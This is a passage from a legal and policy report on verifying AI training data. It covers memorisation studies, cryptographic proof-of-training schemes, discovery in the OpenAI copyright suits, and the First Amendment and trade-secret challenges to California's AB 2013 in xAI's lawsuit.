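Plaintiffs have an interest in methods that count more text as memorised. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that models could reproduce up to 85 or 90 percent of a book after further training. Cooper argues that these figures are not valid evidence of memorisation. The study counted matches as short as five words, gave the models detailed plot summaries that often contained phrases from the book, and searched roughly 100 times as much generated text as the book contained. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, some of them hundreds of words, are real. Current and prospective plaintiffs had already contacted Cooper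 about citing the study in court. A simple safeguard would be to run the same procedure on a book written after the model's training ended and measure how much of that book it appears to recover.

### Proof of training data

An outsider with only the finished model has weak evidence of what data it was trained on. A developer could instead keep evidence while training the model. In proof of learning, an early scheme of this kind, developers saved a log of the training run and a verifier repeated parts of it. But *SciCheck* (2026) recounts that researchers later showed a dishonest developer could forge an acceptable log for less than the cost of honest training.

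Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a stricter version, which they called proof of training data. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer computes a hash of every document, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The developer combines the hashes into one number, which determines the model's random starting weights and the order of the data.
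2. During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints.
3. Afterwards, the developer gives the verifier the data, the code and the checkpoints. The verifier recomputes the number and confirms that the starting weights and the order follow from it.
4. The verifier tests a sample of the data against the checkpoints. A model fits text best just after training on it, so each batch should score highest at the next checkpoint.
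5. The verifier repeats the training between a few checkpoints, especially where the weights changed suspiciously, and compares the results.

In experiments, mostly on a model with 124 million parameters, these checks detected when developers had joined two training runs, invented checkpoints or skipped data they claimed to have used. The new tests used about 1.3 percent as much computation as the original training, not counting any repeated training. The scheme is weakest against omissions, because a verifier can't test for documents it doesn't know about, and repeating a few random stretches of training will probably miss a modest amount of secret data added in one place. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations.

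Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, handle omissions better by recording every update to the weights. Their software stores fingerprints of the weights before and after each step, along with hashes of the data, in a chain of signed records. It also reruns a random 1 percent of the steps to check that the declared data produces the recorded change. A verifier can later check whether a particular piece of text was in the data, and can get evidence if it was not. The system almost always caught added, removed and swapped data when the amount was large enough for someone to corrupt a model deliberately. On a model with 2 billion parameters, it increased training time by at most 19 percent and memory use by at most 11 percent.

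That would be a considerable expense on a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars, though Liu and Sharma's system might get cheaper. The system's guarantees also hold only if the developer can't tamper with the recording software, which runs on the developer's own machines. And the verifier needs the model's weights, so someone who can only use a closed model through its interface can't verify anything. A regulator with confidential access could, but only for models whose developers had recorded the training from the start. Hashes also identify exact text, so a developer that paraphrased a book before training on it would presumably pass a search for the original.

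### Proof without disclosure

Developers would object less to verification if they didn't have to hand over their data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system, ZkAudit, that applies this to training. The developer publishes commitments to its dataset and weights, which keep them hidden but prevent it from swapping in others later, and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can then ask questions about the hidden data and weights and receive answers with proofs. In principle, this could allow auditors to trust the answer to a membership query, which asks whether a particular item was in the training data.

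The obstacle is computing time. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that Kaizen, an earlier system, takes 882 seconds to prove a single training step for a network with 10 million parameters. In their main experiment, Choi and colleagues trained a model twelve times larger, though still tiny by commercial standards, for 18,000 steps. Even ignoring the difference in size, proving all those steps at Kaizen's speed would take about six months.

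Researchers have responded by proving less. *ZKPROV* (2025) ties a model's answers to a dataset without proving each training step. Liang and colleagues leave out the training data. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. They estimate that producing the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with just over 1 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, and that checking it takes less than half a second. These estimates are sums of separate measurements of the main operations, using artificial inputs, so a complete proof could take longer.

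An auditor could use the system for membership inference on a closed model, and the developer couldn't fake the score. But even a genuine score would be subject to the false alarms and missed documents described above. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that cover every training update from proofs that certify one property of the result. Only proofs covering every update address whether the developer used undeclared data, and nobody yet has the resources to produce them for a large model.

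### Inspection under court order

For now, the most direct way to learn what a developer trained on is to sue it. Parties to an American lawsuit can demand relevant evidence from each other through a process called discovery, and a judge can enforce the demand. The suits against OpenAI are the best-known test. Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that the Authors Guild sued in September 2023 and the *New York Times* in December. In April 2025, a dozen similar cases were combined before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan.

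A protocol filed in 2024 in a California lawsuit by authors against OpenAI let the authors' lawyers and experts examine the company's training data at its San Francisco office, on a secured computer without internet access. They had to leave their phones outside but could take notes. For the *Times* and the *Daily News*, OpenAI set up two virtual machines (computers simulated in software) on which the newspapers' experts could search the training data.

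In November 2024 the newspapers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased the newspapers' programs and search results from one of these machines. Their side had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of that month. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the file names and folder structure, so the newspapers could not use it to show where OpenAI had used their articles. They said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a change of settings that the newspapers had requested. The training data survived, and the experts could repeat the work. The authors faced a more serious loss, because in 2022, before anyone sued, OpenAI had deleted two collections of books used for GPT-3. Inspection cannot recover data that a developer has destroyed, which is a good argument for requiring developers to keep their training data.

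Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, list five kinds of dispute over evidence in the *Times* case: trade secrets, users' privacy, the burden of producing the material, the form of access and what OpenAI had to retain. More generally, they write, a court may refuse access until the plaintiff shows why it is necessary, which the plaintiff often can't do without access. Courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of 24 disputes over the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence.

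Plaintiffs who gain access to training data must also know how to search it. Shen and colleagues point out that an inspector who looks for matching strings of words will miss paraphrases and translations. Still, the OpenAI plaintiffs have got much further than any reader of a public summary could. Publishers now assert claims over 10.8 million works, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). OpenAI argues that pretraining on articles was transformative, meaning it put them to a new purpose (PayAuthors, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*, 2026). The dispute is therefore mainly about whether the training was lawful, and much less about whether it happened. In November 2026 both sides were waiting for Judge Stein to rule without a trial.

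There is more dispute about what the models reproduce. OpenAI reports that its expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000. This evidence comes from a party to the case, and it measures what ordinary users receive, whereas Ahmed and colleagues measured what a determined tester could obtain. In two earlier American cases, against Anthropic and Meta, the judges noted that the plaintiffs had brought no compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their works. By contrast, Ahmed and colleagues report that a German court, in a case brought against OpenAI by the music-rights society GEMA, found that both the outputs and the memorised text inside the model could infringe copyright. That ruling was under appeal at the time.

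Discovery can therefore uncover omissions that no test of the model would find, but it takes years and requires a plaintiff with a legal claim and the money to pursue it. Its findings also stay largely with the parties. OpenAI, for example, filed the full version of its October 2026 brief under seal, and the public can read only a redacted copy.

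## Compelled speech and the American First Amendment

AB 2013, California's training-data law, requires every developer to disclose information to the public that it might prefer to withhold. By contrast, a court that orders OpenAI to let a newspaper's experts search its data is gathering evidence for one dispute. The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts laws that compel public disclosures, and a federal appeals court is now considering whether it allows AB 2013.

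### Why an order to publish regulates speech

The First Amendment bars the government from "abridging the freedom of speech", and the Supreme Court has long held that this includes the freedom to stay silent. In *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943), it ruled that public schools could not make pupils salute the flag. This freedom also covers statements of fact. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached charities. Many donors would have wanted the figures, but the Court reasoned that making people say something they would otherwise leave out changes the content of what they say, and that the state could have published the figures itself.

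Companies also have a right not to be compelled to speak, though courts protect it less when a company is talking about what it sells. If courts protected it fully, a food company could refuse to list its ingredients. In the AI litigation, the parties disagree about how good a reason the government needs to impose a duty to publish, but hardly anyone disputes that such a duty regulates speech.

### The three tests

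Courts answer that question with one of three tests. The table follows the account by Sokhansanj and Arnold.

| Test | Laws it covers | What the law must satisfy | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Laws that depend on the content of speech, unless an exception applies | It serves a compelling state interest and is narrowly tailored to it | The law falls |
| *Central Hudson* | Regulation of commercial speech | The interest is substantial, the law directly advances it, and the law is no more extensive than necessary | Varies |
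| *Zauderer* | Compelled commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | It is reasonably related to a substantial interest and is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome | The law survives |

Strict scrutiny is the default for laws that single out speech by its subject, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), a case about a town's sign rules. Under that standard, a law is narrowly tailored only if the government has no less restrictive way to achieve the same goal.

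In *Central Hudson* (1980), the Court struck down a New York rule that banned electricity companies from advertising to promote the use of electricity. The Court accepted that saving energy was a substantial interest and that the ban directly advanced it, but rejected the ban because it also stopped companies from promoting devices that would save energy. The test from the case protects only speech that is not misleading and concerns lawful activity. Later decisions require a reasonable fit between a law and its aim, so the government doesn't have to show that no milder law would work.

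In *Zauderer* (1985), an Ohio lawyer advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device. He told them they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but not that they might still owe court costs. Ohio disciplined him for the omission, and the Supreme Court upheld that part of the discipline. It reasoned that an advertiser has only a minimal interest in withholding facts about his own services.

In the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, a commercial disclosure that fails *Zauderer* can still survive under *Central Hudson*. A disclosure that is not commercial speech faces strict scrutiny instead. A company challenging a disclosure law therefore tries to show that the speech is not commercial or, if that fails, that it is controversial.

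### How "commercial" and "uncontroversial" changed

Until 2018, courts usually applied *Zauderer* to factual disclosures by businesses. That year the Supreme Court decided *NIFLA v. Becerra*, which concerned a California law on crisis pregnancy centres. These centres generally try to dissuade women from having abortions. The law required licensed centres to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The notice was accurate, but the Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice did not describe the centres' own services and abortion was a controversial topic. The Court also wrote that it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. Both sides in later cases have therefore relied on *NIFLA*.

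The Ninth Circuit read the decision narrowly at first. In *CTIA v. Berkeley* (2019), it upheld a city ordinance that made shops warn customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. The court acknowledged disagreement about the danger, but found that the warning was literally true and did not make shops take sides in a heated political controversy. Later panels, however, ruled against cancer warnings for acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some cooked foods, and glyphosate, a weedkiller, because scientists disagreed about the risk. A scientific dispute can therefore make a subject too controversial for *Zauderer* even if few voters have an opinion on it.

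Two decisions in 2024 narrowed the meaning of "commercial". In one, *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the company formerly called Twitter challenged a California law that required social media companies to report on their content moderation, including whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and foreign political interference. The Ninth Circuit thought the state could probably require a company to disclose its existing terms of service. But the reports would reveal a company's opinions, such as whether it considered news about a seized laptop to be foreign interference (an example from the opinion, reproduced on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy). The court applied strict scrutiny and found that the requirement probably failed it.

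*NetChoice v. Bonta*, the other 2024 case, concerned a California law that required online services to assess and report on the risks their products posed to children, along with their plans to reduce those risks. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, the court blocked the reporting requirement because it made businesses "opine on" harm to children from online content. The case matters for AI because laws on frontier models also require companies to assess the risks of their own products.

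The court moved the other way in *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), which upheld an Oregon law that makes drug manufacturers report information about prices. The judges reasoned that the older definition of commercial speech came from cases about advertising and fits compelled disclosures badly, because companies make those disclosures to obey the law, not to sell something. They asked whether the disclosure gave economic information about a particular product and had no independent expressive meaning. A list of datasets fits that description better than it fits *X Corp.*

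In the most recent decision, the Ninth Circuit treated similar-looking duties in California's climate laws differently. On 9 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court let the state require large companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It held that two other duties probably violated the First Amendment: reporting indirect emissions from suppliers and customers, and publishing reports on the financial risks companies face from climate change.

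FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* reported that, at the January hearing, the judges looked for a line between standardized factual data and narratives that depend on a company's judgement. The outcome roughly follows that line. Indirect emissions are hard to classify because they are reported as a number, but a company has to estimate that number from activities it doesn't control. A legislature therefore can't be sure that requiring a figure makes a disclosure purely factual.

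### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, which now operates as SpaceXAI, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint as calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". In January the company asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop California from enforcing the law against it while the case continued. It argued that the law compelled its speech, was too vague to follow, and took its property without compensation, a claim that belongs with the law of trade secrets.

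The dispute looks smaller than its rhetoric suggests. According to a footnote in xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company had already published a brief disclosure that it believed revealed no trade secrets. It feared that California would find this disclosure inadequate and demand more.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reproduces much of his reasoning. He found that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech and applied *Central Hudson*. He said xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", but to get an injunction it had to show that it was likely to prevail. That remark is a limited warning to California, because Bernal had little evidence about what consumers would do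 with the summaries and left open that such evidence might favour either side.

### The speech argument, step by step

xAI's argument has several premises, and California needs to defeat only some of them. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit organisation, answered most of them in a brief supporting the state, which 28 scholars and civil society groups joined.

1. AB 2013 compels speech with a specified content, so strict scrutiny applies unless the law falls within an exception. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) accept that the law compels speech, and Bernal also started from strict scrutiny. The disagreement is about the exception for commercial speech.

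2. The summaries are not commercial, because commercial speech does no more than propose a transaction. xAI relied on a Supreme Court opinion for this definition, but Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology point out that the company left out the word "usually" in front of it. In the Ninth Circuit, a disclosure can also be commercial if it informs people about an actual or potential transaction. Bernal thought AB 2013 did this by helping people to choose between models.

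3. xAI has no economic motive to publish the information. This is true, but a drug company has no economic motive to list side effects either. If reluctance made speech non-commercial, almost no compulsory product label would qualify as commercial speech.

4. *Stolfi* does not apply, because it concerned reports to a government agency and AB 2013 requires publication. The state's supporters reply that the Oregon agency publishes what it receives, except for trade secrets. They add that the difference has no bearing on why *Stolfi* rejected a definition designed for advertising. The exception for trade secrets is a real difference between the laws, but it matters more to xAI's property claim.

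5. The law resembles the one in *X Corp.*, because it makes a company explain itself. xAI points to two of the law's topics, how the datasets further the system's purpose and why the developer cleaned them. These are the topics closest to opinion. But a developer can answer that it removed duplicates to improve accuracy without taking a position on anything the public argues about.

6. The law discriminates by viewpoint. In its motion, xAI argued that California exempted security, aviation and defence systems because it favoured their purposes, and that it wanted to expose data it considered biased. Bernal noted that the passage about biased data came from a labour federation that supported the bill, and that nothing in the statute seeks to change what models say. The argument from the exemptions seems weak too, because an aircraft-control system does not express a view that a chatbot opposes.

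7. Even under a milder test, the law does too little for consumers. xAI says that people care how a model performs, that test results would tell them more, and that only competitors can use information about datasets. It also objects that the law covers models released since 2022, including ones that few people still use. Bernal replied that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could make use of the information. Someone with a medical question, for instance, might want to know whether a model had trained on medical data.

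xAI has little chance on the first six premises before judges who follow *Stolfi*. The seventh is a bigger problem for California if *Central Hudson* applies, because the state could lose under either reading of its law. If a general description satisfies the law, xAI can point to disclosures like OpenAI's, which names no dataset, and question whether they help anyone. If the law demands a detailed list, xAI can argue that the requirement is more extensive than necessary.

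The legal theory also depends on the summaries being useful to customers, who have less use for them than rights holders and journalists do. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology suggest that the summaries might interest a financial adviser who must justify relying on a tool, a company that could be liable for the AI product it buys, or a parent worried that a child's chatbot was trained on images of abuse. Such customers exist, but California might have to show that summaries as general as those published so far would help them.

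### Does *Zauderer* cover only misleading advertising?

California would avoid most of this difficulty under *Zauderer* because the state would not have to prove that the law is no broader than necessary. xAI argues that the test applies only when the state is correcting misleading advertising. AB 2013 does not correct advertising, so if xAI is right, *Central Hudson* is the most lenient test available.

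The argument starts from the facts of *Zauderer*, where the lawyer's advertisement was misleading without the missing sentence and Ohio could have restricted it for that reason. California's supporters answer that the Supreme Court gave a broader reason, which was that the advertiser had only a minimal interest in withholding facts. They also cite the legal scholar Robert Post, who argues that the First Amendment protects commercial speech mainly for its audience's benefit. On that view, a law that gives the audience more accurate information serves the amendment's purpose.

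xAI's next premise is that the Supreme Court has applied the test only to misleading advertising. Bernal found this persuasive. He wrote that he might be inclined to consider AB 2013's disclosures factual and uncontroversial, but that the case was "even further afield" from the original setting than one in which the Court had used *Central Hudson*. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology reply that the Court cited *Zauderer* for disclosures by social media companies in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), without mentioning deception. That is only modest support, because the Court did not decide how far the test reaches.

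The Ninth Circuit has already extended the test, although the last premise is that lower courts should not do so on their own. In *CTIA* it directly considered whether the test applies when the state is not preventing deception, and held that it does. Other appeals courts agree. One applied the test to country-of-origin labels on meat, and another to labels on products containing mercury.

A three-judge panel must normally follow its own court's precedents, so Bernal's choice of *Central Hudson* looks like the weakest part of his order. xAI's reading has a better chance with the Supreme Court or a larger panel of Ninth Circuit judges, which could overrule *CTIA*. Sokhansanj and Arnold call the reading a minority position but say it could unsettle product labelling generally if it spread.

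### Is the law too vague?

The Constitution's guarantee of due process means that a law must give fair notice of what it requires. Courts apply this rule more strictly when a law affects speech, because people unsure what the law means may protect themselves by saying too little or too much.

xAI complained that AB 2013 doesn't define "dataset" or "data point". The company could not tell whether to treat each website as a dataset or to describe the public internet as one, or whether a "high-level summary" should be "100 words or 100 pages". The summary must also include the twelve listed topics but is "not limited to" them, so a developer could cover all twelve and still leave something out. Finally, the statute refers in one place to data used to train a system and in another to data used in its development, which may be a larger set.

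Bernal answered that the list makes "high-level summary" clear enough, and that xAI had used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its own complaint. Ninth Circuit precedent allows some laws that list no factors, so an incomplete list was probably acceptable. He left the difference between training and development for later, when the parties could present evidence about legislative intent and industry usage. He also declined to decide how the law treats systems licensed from others, because xAI hadn't claimed to have any.

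This seems right for a company that honestly tries to answer all twelve topics. xAI's complaint about length is fairer, since developers can't know how much detail California will accept until it challenges somebody's summary or issues guidance. But this uncertainty has so far worked in developers' favour, because they have published very little and xAI did not point to any penalty for doing so.

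### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and Bernal paused the case in his own court. Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, quotes the company's opening brief in May as calling the ruling "flawed from top to bottom". As MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) summarises it, xAI argued that California had defended the law only by appealing to consumer curiosity, which Bernal himself had acknowledged was not enough. He had then refused the injunction on the speculation that the state might find a better reason later.

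Under *Central Hudson* the state has to justify its law, so a court that is unsure whether the justification works has some reason to rule against the state. But a company seeking a preliminary injunction must show that it will probably win, and Bernal held xAI to that requirement.

California replied in July that the summaries are factual product disclosures. The state argued that they help people compare systems and see where a system's biases or limitations might come from (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). This argument is sensible but slightly awkward, because xAI's claim of viewpoint discrimination also depends on the law being about bias. The safest version of the argument for California is the one Bernal adopted, that bias is one of many things a customer may care about and the state takes no position on it.

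Several groups filed briefs for California the same month. *xAI v. Bonta*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues for a relaxed test for laws that promote the flow of accurate information about products. The institute usually defends free speech against the government, so its support for the state carries some weight. A group of AI researchers argued on technical grounds that nobody can meaningfully assess a model without basic information about its data, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). xAI answered in September that rivals could learn which data to collect from even a partial account of its sources.

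At the hearing on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, Popular AI reports. The question is difficult because customers might be curious about almost anything, including a developer's source code or its employees' politics. The *X Corp.* judges had likewise worried that every compelled statement about a business might count as commercial. *Zauderer* supplies some limits, since it would exclude opinions and disputed claims, and a demand for source code would probably be unduly burdensome. A limit based only on what consumers find useful would be much harder to draw.

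The Ninth Circuit had not published a decision by 28 November. The ruling will settle only whether California can enforce the law against xAI while the case continues, but its reasoning could apply much more broadly.

### Facts, judgements and four examples

A company can report a fact without endorsing anyone's opinion. When the government requires a developer to disclose when it collected its data, the government chooses the topic, but the answer depends on what happened. A developer required to say whether its product is dangerous has to decide what counts as danger and how much is acceptable, often using categories that the government wrote. Officials who dislike that judgment can press the company to change it, whereas pressing it to change a date would be asking it to lie. Courts therefore have good reason to be more suspicious of laws that require such judgments, although under *Riley*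 even accurate figures can get strict scrutiny when the speech is not commercial.

A required list of data sources is the easiest disclosure to defend. It describes a product, the developer writes it in its own words, and it is literally true unless the developer makes a mistake or lies. Under *Zauderer* the main question would be how burdensome the list is to produce, which depends on how much detail is required. Naming the thousand most-used websites should be acceptable, since the developer's own crawler records them. Tracing the origin of every document in datasets bought from others could be as difficult as estimating a supplier's emissions. Under *Central Hudson* a state should explain why customers need a thousand names rather than just categories.

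A law that made developers state whether their data is biased would probably fail, because bias has no agreed measure. A dataset may contain more writing by men than by women, or more from one political party than another, and people disagree about whether to compare it with the population, the published record or the truth. The developer would have to take sides, as social media companies would have had to do in *X Corp.* The state would do better to ask for the languages in the data, their proportions, and the results of any bias tests the developer has already run. xAI voluntarily publishes some results on political bias, so the industry would not find the request strange.

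California's SB 53 requires a published plan for managing catastrophic risk, which contains both facts and judgements. The developer can state as fact which tests it runs and who may stop a release, but whether the remaining danger is acceptable is an opinion. *NetChoice* and the ruling on climate-risk reports both favour a challenger to the law. The cases on acrylamide and glyphosate might too, because experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. California could answer that it wants the developer's plan for its own product, in the developer's words. This is similar to requiring disclosure of existing policies, which *X Corp.* left room for. The answer is weaker if the developer would have had no plan without the law.

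A disclosure law on catastrophic risk might survive even strict scrutiny, since few interests are more compelling than preventing mass deaths. The state would have more difficulty showing that the law is narrowly tailored. A company could argue that a confidential report would let regulators prevent the same harm without forcing the company to speak to the public. The state would then have to show that publication adds protection, for instance because outside scientists find mistakes that officials miss.

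Whether a warning written by the state survives a First Amendment challenge depends on its wording and size. "This chatbot is a computer program and can make mistakes" is true and hardly anyone disputes it, so it should pass under *Zauderer*. "This chatbot may damage your child's mental health" would invite the objection that defeated the cancer warnings, unless the research became much more settled. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit blocked San Francisco's health warning on advertisements for sugary drinks because it had to fill 20 percent of the advertisement, and the city had not shown that a smaller one would be inadequate. A rule requiring a chatbot to repeat a long warning before every answer would face the same problem.

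Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts, connect them to a product, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. This is good legal advice, but people often learn little from the facts that are safest to demand, such as that a developer's data may include copyrighted work. People most want to know whether a powerful model is safe, and answering that requires a judgement.

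### What the Ninth Circuit's decision could change

The choice of test matters more to other laws than which side wins this appeal.

| Possible ruling | AB 2013 | Other transparency laws |
|---|---|---|
| California wins under *Zauderer* | Stays in force, with little prospect of xAI winning later on speech | Factual disclosures are fairly safe, but required judgements remain open to challenge |
| California wins under *Central Hudson* | Stays in force, but xAI can try again with more evidence | States need evidence that each disclosure is useful and not excessive |
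| xAI wins under *Central Hudson* | California cannot enforce it against xAI for now | States need narrower laws and better evidence |
| xAI wins under strict scrutiny | California cannot enforce it against xAI for now | Most duties to publish become vulnerable, including safety plans |
| xAI wins only on vagueness or property | California cannot enforce it against xAI for now | Legislatures can respond with clearer terms or protection for secrets |

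The court could also divide the law, as it did with the climate rules, and block only the required disclosures about a developer's purposes. Or it could agree with Bernal that the evidence is insufficient and say little about the tests, which would give legislators little new guidance.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and might put nearly any disclosure law at risk. It adds that even the intermediate test would give companies a stronger basis for suing and delaying new rules. But people on California's side who spoke to Transformer thought xAI was unlikely to win.

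SB 53 is in real danger because it is a California law and its safety plans are harder to defend than a list of datasets. The threat is more limited elsewhere. Ninth Circuit decisions do not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, and the Second Circuit, which covers New York, upheld the mercury labels. xAI also challenged AB 2013 on speech grounds only as it applies to xAI, so winning that claim would not by itself release OpenAI or Anthropic from the law. A ruling that ingredient-style disclosures are not commercial speech would conflict with *CTIA* and *Stolfi*, and the state would almost certainly ask a larger panel to reconsider it.

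The Supreme Court could change the law for the whole country, perhaps through a case that has nothing to do with AI. As of July 2026, it had a pending request to pause the *Stolfi* ruling. A federal law replacing the state laws would not avoid the problem, because the First Amendment limits Congress too. A House bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would have the Federal Trade Commission set rules for disclosing training data, and a developer could challenge those rules with most of the arguments xAI is making now.

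## Trade secrets and disclosure to a regulator in confidence

xAI also argues that AB 2013 takes its property. The company says that facts about its training data are trade secrets, and the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without just compensation. Developers can raise this objection to almost any duty to publish. Governments often respond by asking for the information in confidence, as the European Commission began to do in August 2026.

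### Which facts about a model are secret

Under California law, information is a trade secret if it has economic value because people who could profit from it do not know it, and if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. US federal law and an EU directive use similar definitions. Companies also keep plenty of information private that would not benefit a rival and so does not qualify.

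| Fact about a model | What a rival would gain | Trade secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Name of a dataset | Little if the whole industry uses it, more if it is obscure and useful | Sometimes |
| List of data vendors | A chance to approach the same vendors and guess the developer's plans | Often, except for deals already announced |
| Mixing proportions (the share of each kind of data) | The result of expensive experiments | Almost certainly |
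| Filtering rules | A better dataset, if the rules are exact | Exact rules only |
| Safety test result | Usually little | Rarely |

Of the information about training data, the proportions in which sources are mixed have the strongest claim to trade secret protection. Developers find good proportions by training many small models on different mixtures, and a rival who knew them could skip that work. For other information about the data, the claim depends heavily on the level of detail. A competitor learns nothing from the statement "We removed low-quality pages", but might save months by seeing the code that decides which pages are low-quality.

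Safety results are harder to classify as trade secrets. A bad result can lose a developer customers, but because they learn the truth, not because a rival uses the information. American courts sometimes protect records of failed attempts, since a competitor could use them to avoid repeating the failures. A detailed account of five safeguards that did not work might therefore qualify, but the bare fact that a model helped novices plan a biological attack probably would not. There may still be good security reasons, unrelated to trade secrecy, to withhold the details of that fact.

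It is hard for an outsider to judge whether a fact is valuable because it is secret, since that requires knowing both the fact, which the developer refuses to disclose, and what competitors know. Courts address this by reading the material in private. California also requires a company that sues over a stolen trade secret to identify it with reasonable particularity before it can demand evidence from the other side. AB 2013 has no comparable procedure, so nobody rules on whether the details a developer omits deserved protection.

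### When publication becomes a taking

The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental studies of its pesticides. It gave the studies to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) because it could not sell the pesticides without registering them. Monsanto sued because the law let the EPA publish some of this data and use it when considering competitors' applications.

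The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property. Whether the government had taken Monsanto's depended on what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted each study. Before October 1972, the pesticide statute did not guarantee secrecy, so Monsanto had no claim over earlier studies. From then until September 1978, the statute let companies mark data as trade secrets and barred the EPA from revealing it, so publishing studies submitted in that period would be a taking. Congress then changed the statute to allow publication of health and safety data, while still protecting most information about manufacturing processes. Monsanto knew this when it submitted its later studies in return for permission to sell its pesticides, so it had no claim over those either.

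Even for the middle period, the Court would not stop the EPA from publishing, because Monsanto could sue for compensation afterwards. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for what it takes but does not forbid the taking.

A legislature can thus avoid many takings claims by announcing its rule before companies hand anything over. But this reasoning, taken to its limit, would let a state abolish any trade secret by giving notice. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for Massachusetts, declined to extend it that far. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand in order of weight, and allowed the state to publish the lists if this could reduce risks to health. The court struck the law down, although the judges in the majority differed in their reasons. The lead opinion reasoned that the companies,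 unlike Monsanto, had not made a voluntary exchange, because all they got in return for their recipes was permission to go on selling a lawful product.

The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), about a rule that made farmers give up part of their raisin crop. It held that selling raisins is not a special benefit that the government may grant in exchange for people's property, and it distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about dangerous pesticides. Much may therefore depend on whether judges see a language model as more like a pesticide or more like raisins. The pesticide comparison seems logical to me for a duty to disclose tests of whether a frontier model can help build weapons, since that information concerns the hazard itself. The comparison is much weaker for a duty to list the websites used to train an ordinary chatbot.

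### Why xAI's claim failed, and what could revive it

xAI pleaded the claim in two forms, as Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains. One is that forced publication is a taking in itself, whatever the circumstances. The other is that AB 2013 upsets the expectations on which xAI reasonably relied when it invested.

Judge Bernal did not have to choose between them, because xAI had not shown that it had a trade secret. He accepted that datasets and details about them could hypothetically be trade secrets, but he found the company's pleading "generalized" and "abstract", according to *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026). *When Courts Become the Regulator* (Loring, 2026) reports that xAI had described how AI developers in general treat their data, but had not shown how its own datasets differed from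 its competitors' in ways that deserved protection.

xAI can repair this. It could give the court a sealed description of particular datasets, what they cost and what a rival could do with their names. It would then have to show that AB 2013 really requires it to publish those details. OpenAI and Anthropic have posted summaries that reveal very little, and if California accepts them, Sokhansanj expects that xAI would have to explain why its own summary must give away more. The vagueness of the statute hurts xAI here, although it helps the company's separate argument about fair notice.

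Loring thinks the argument from expectations is harder to rebut for older models. California's governor signed AB 2013 in September 2024, but the law covers systems released since January 2022. xAI released Grok-1 in 2023 and Grok-2 in August 2024, so it chose the data for both before it could have known that the law would apply. It had also submitted nothing to the state, which makes it difficult to say that it accepted disclosure in exchange for a licence.

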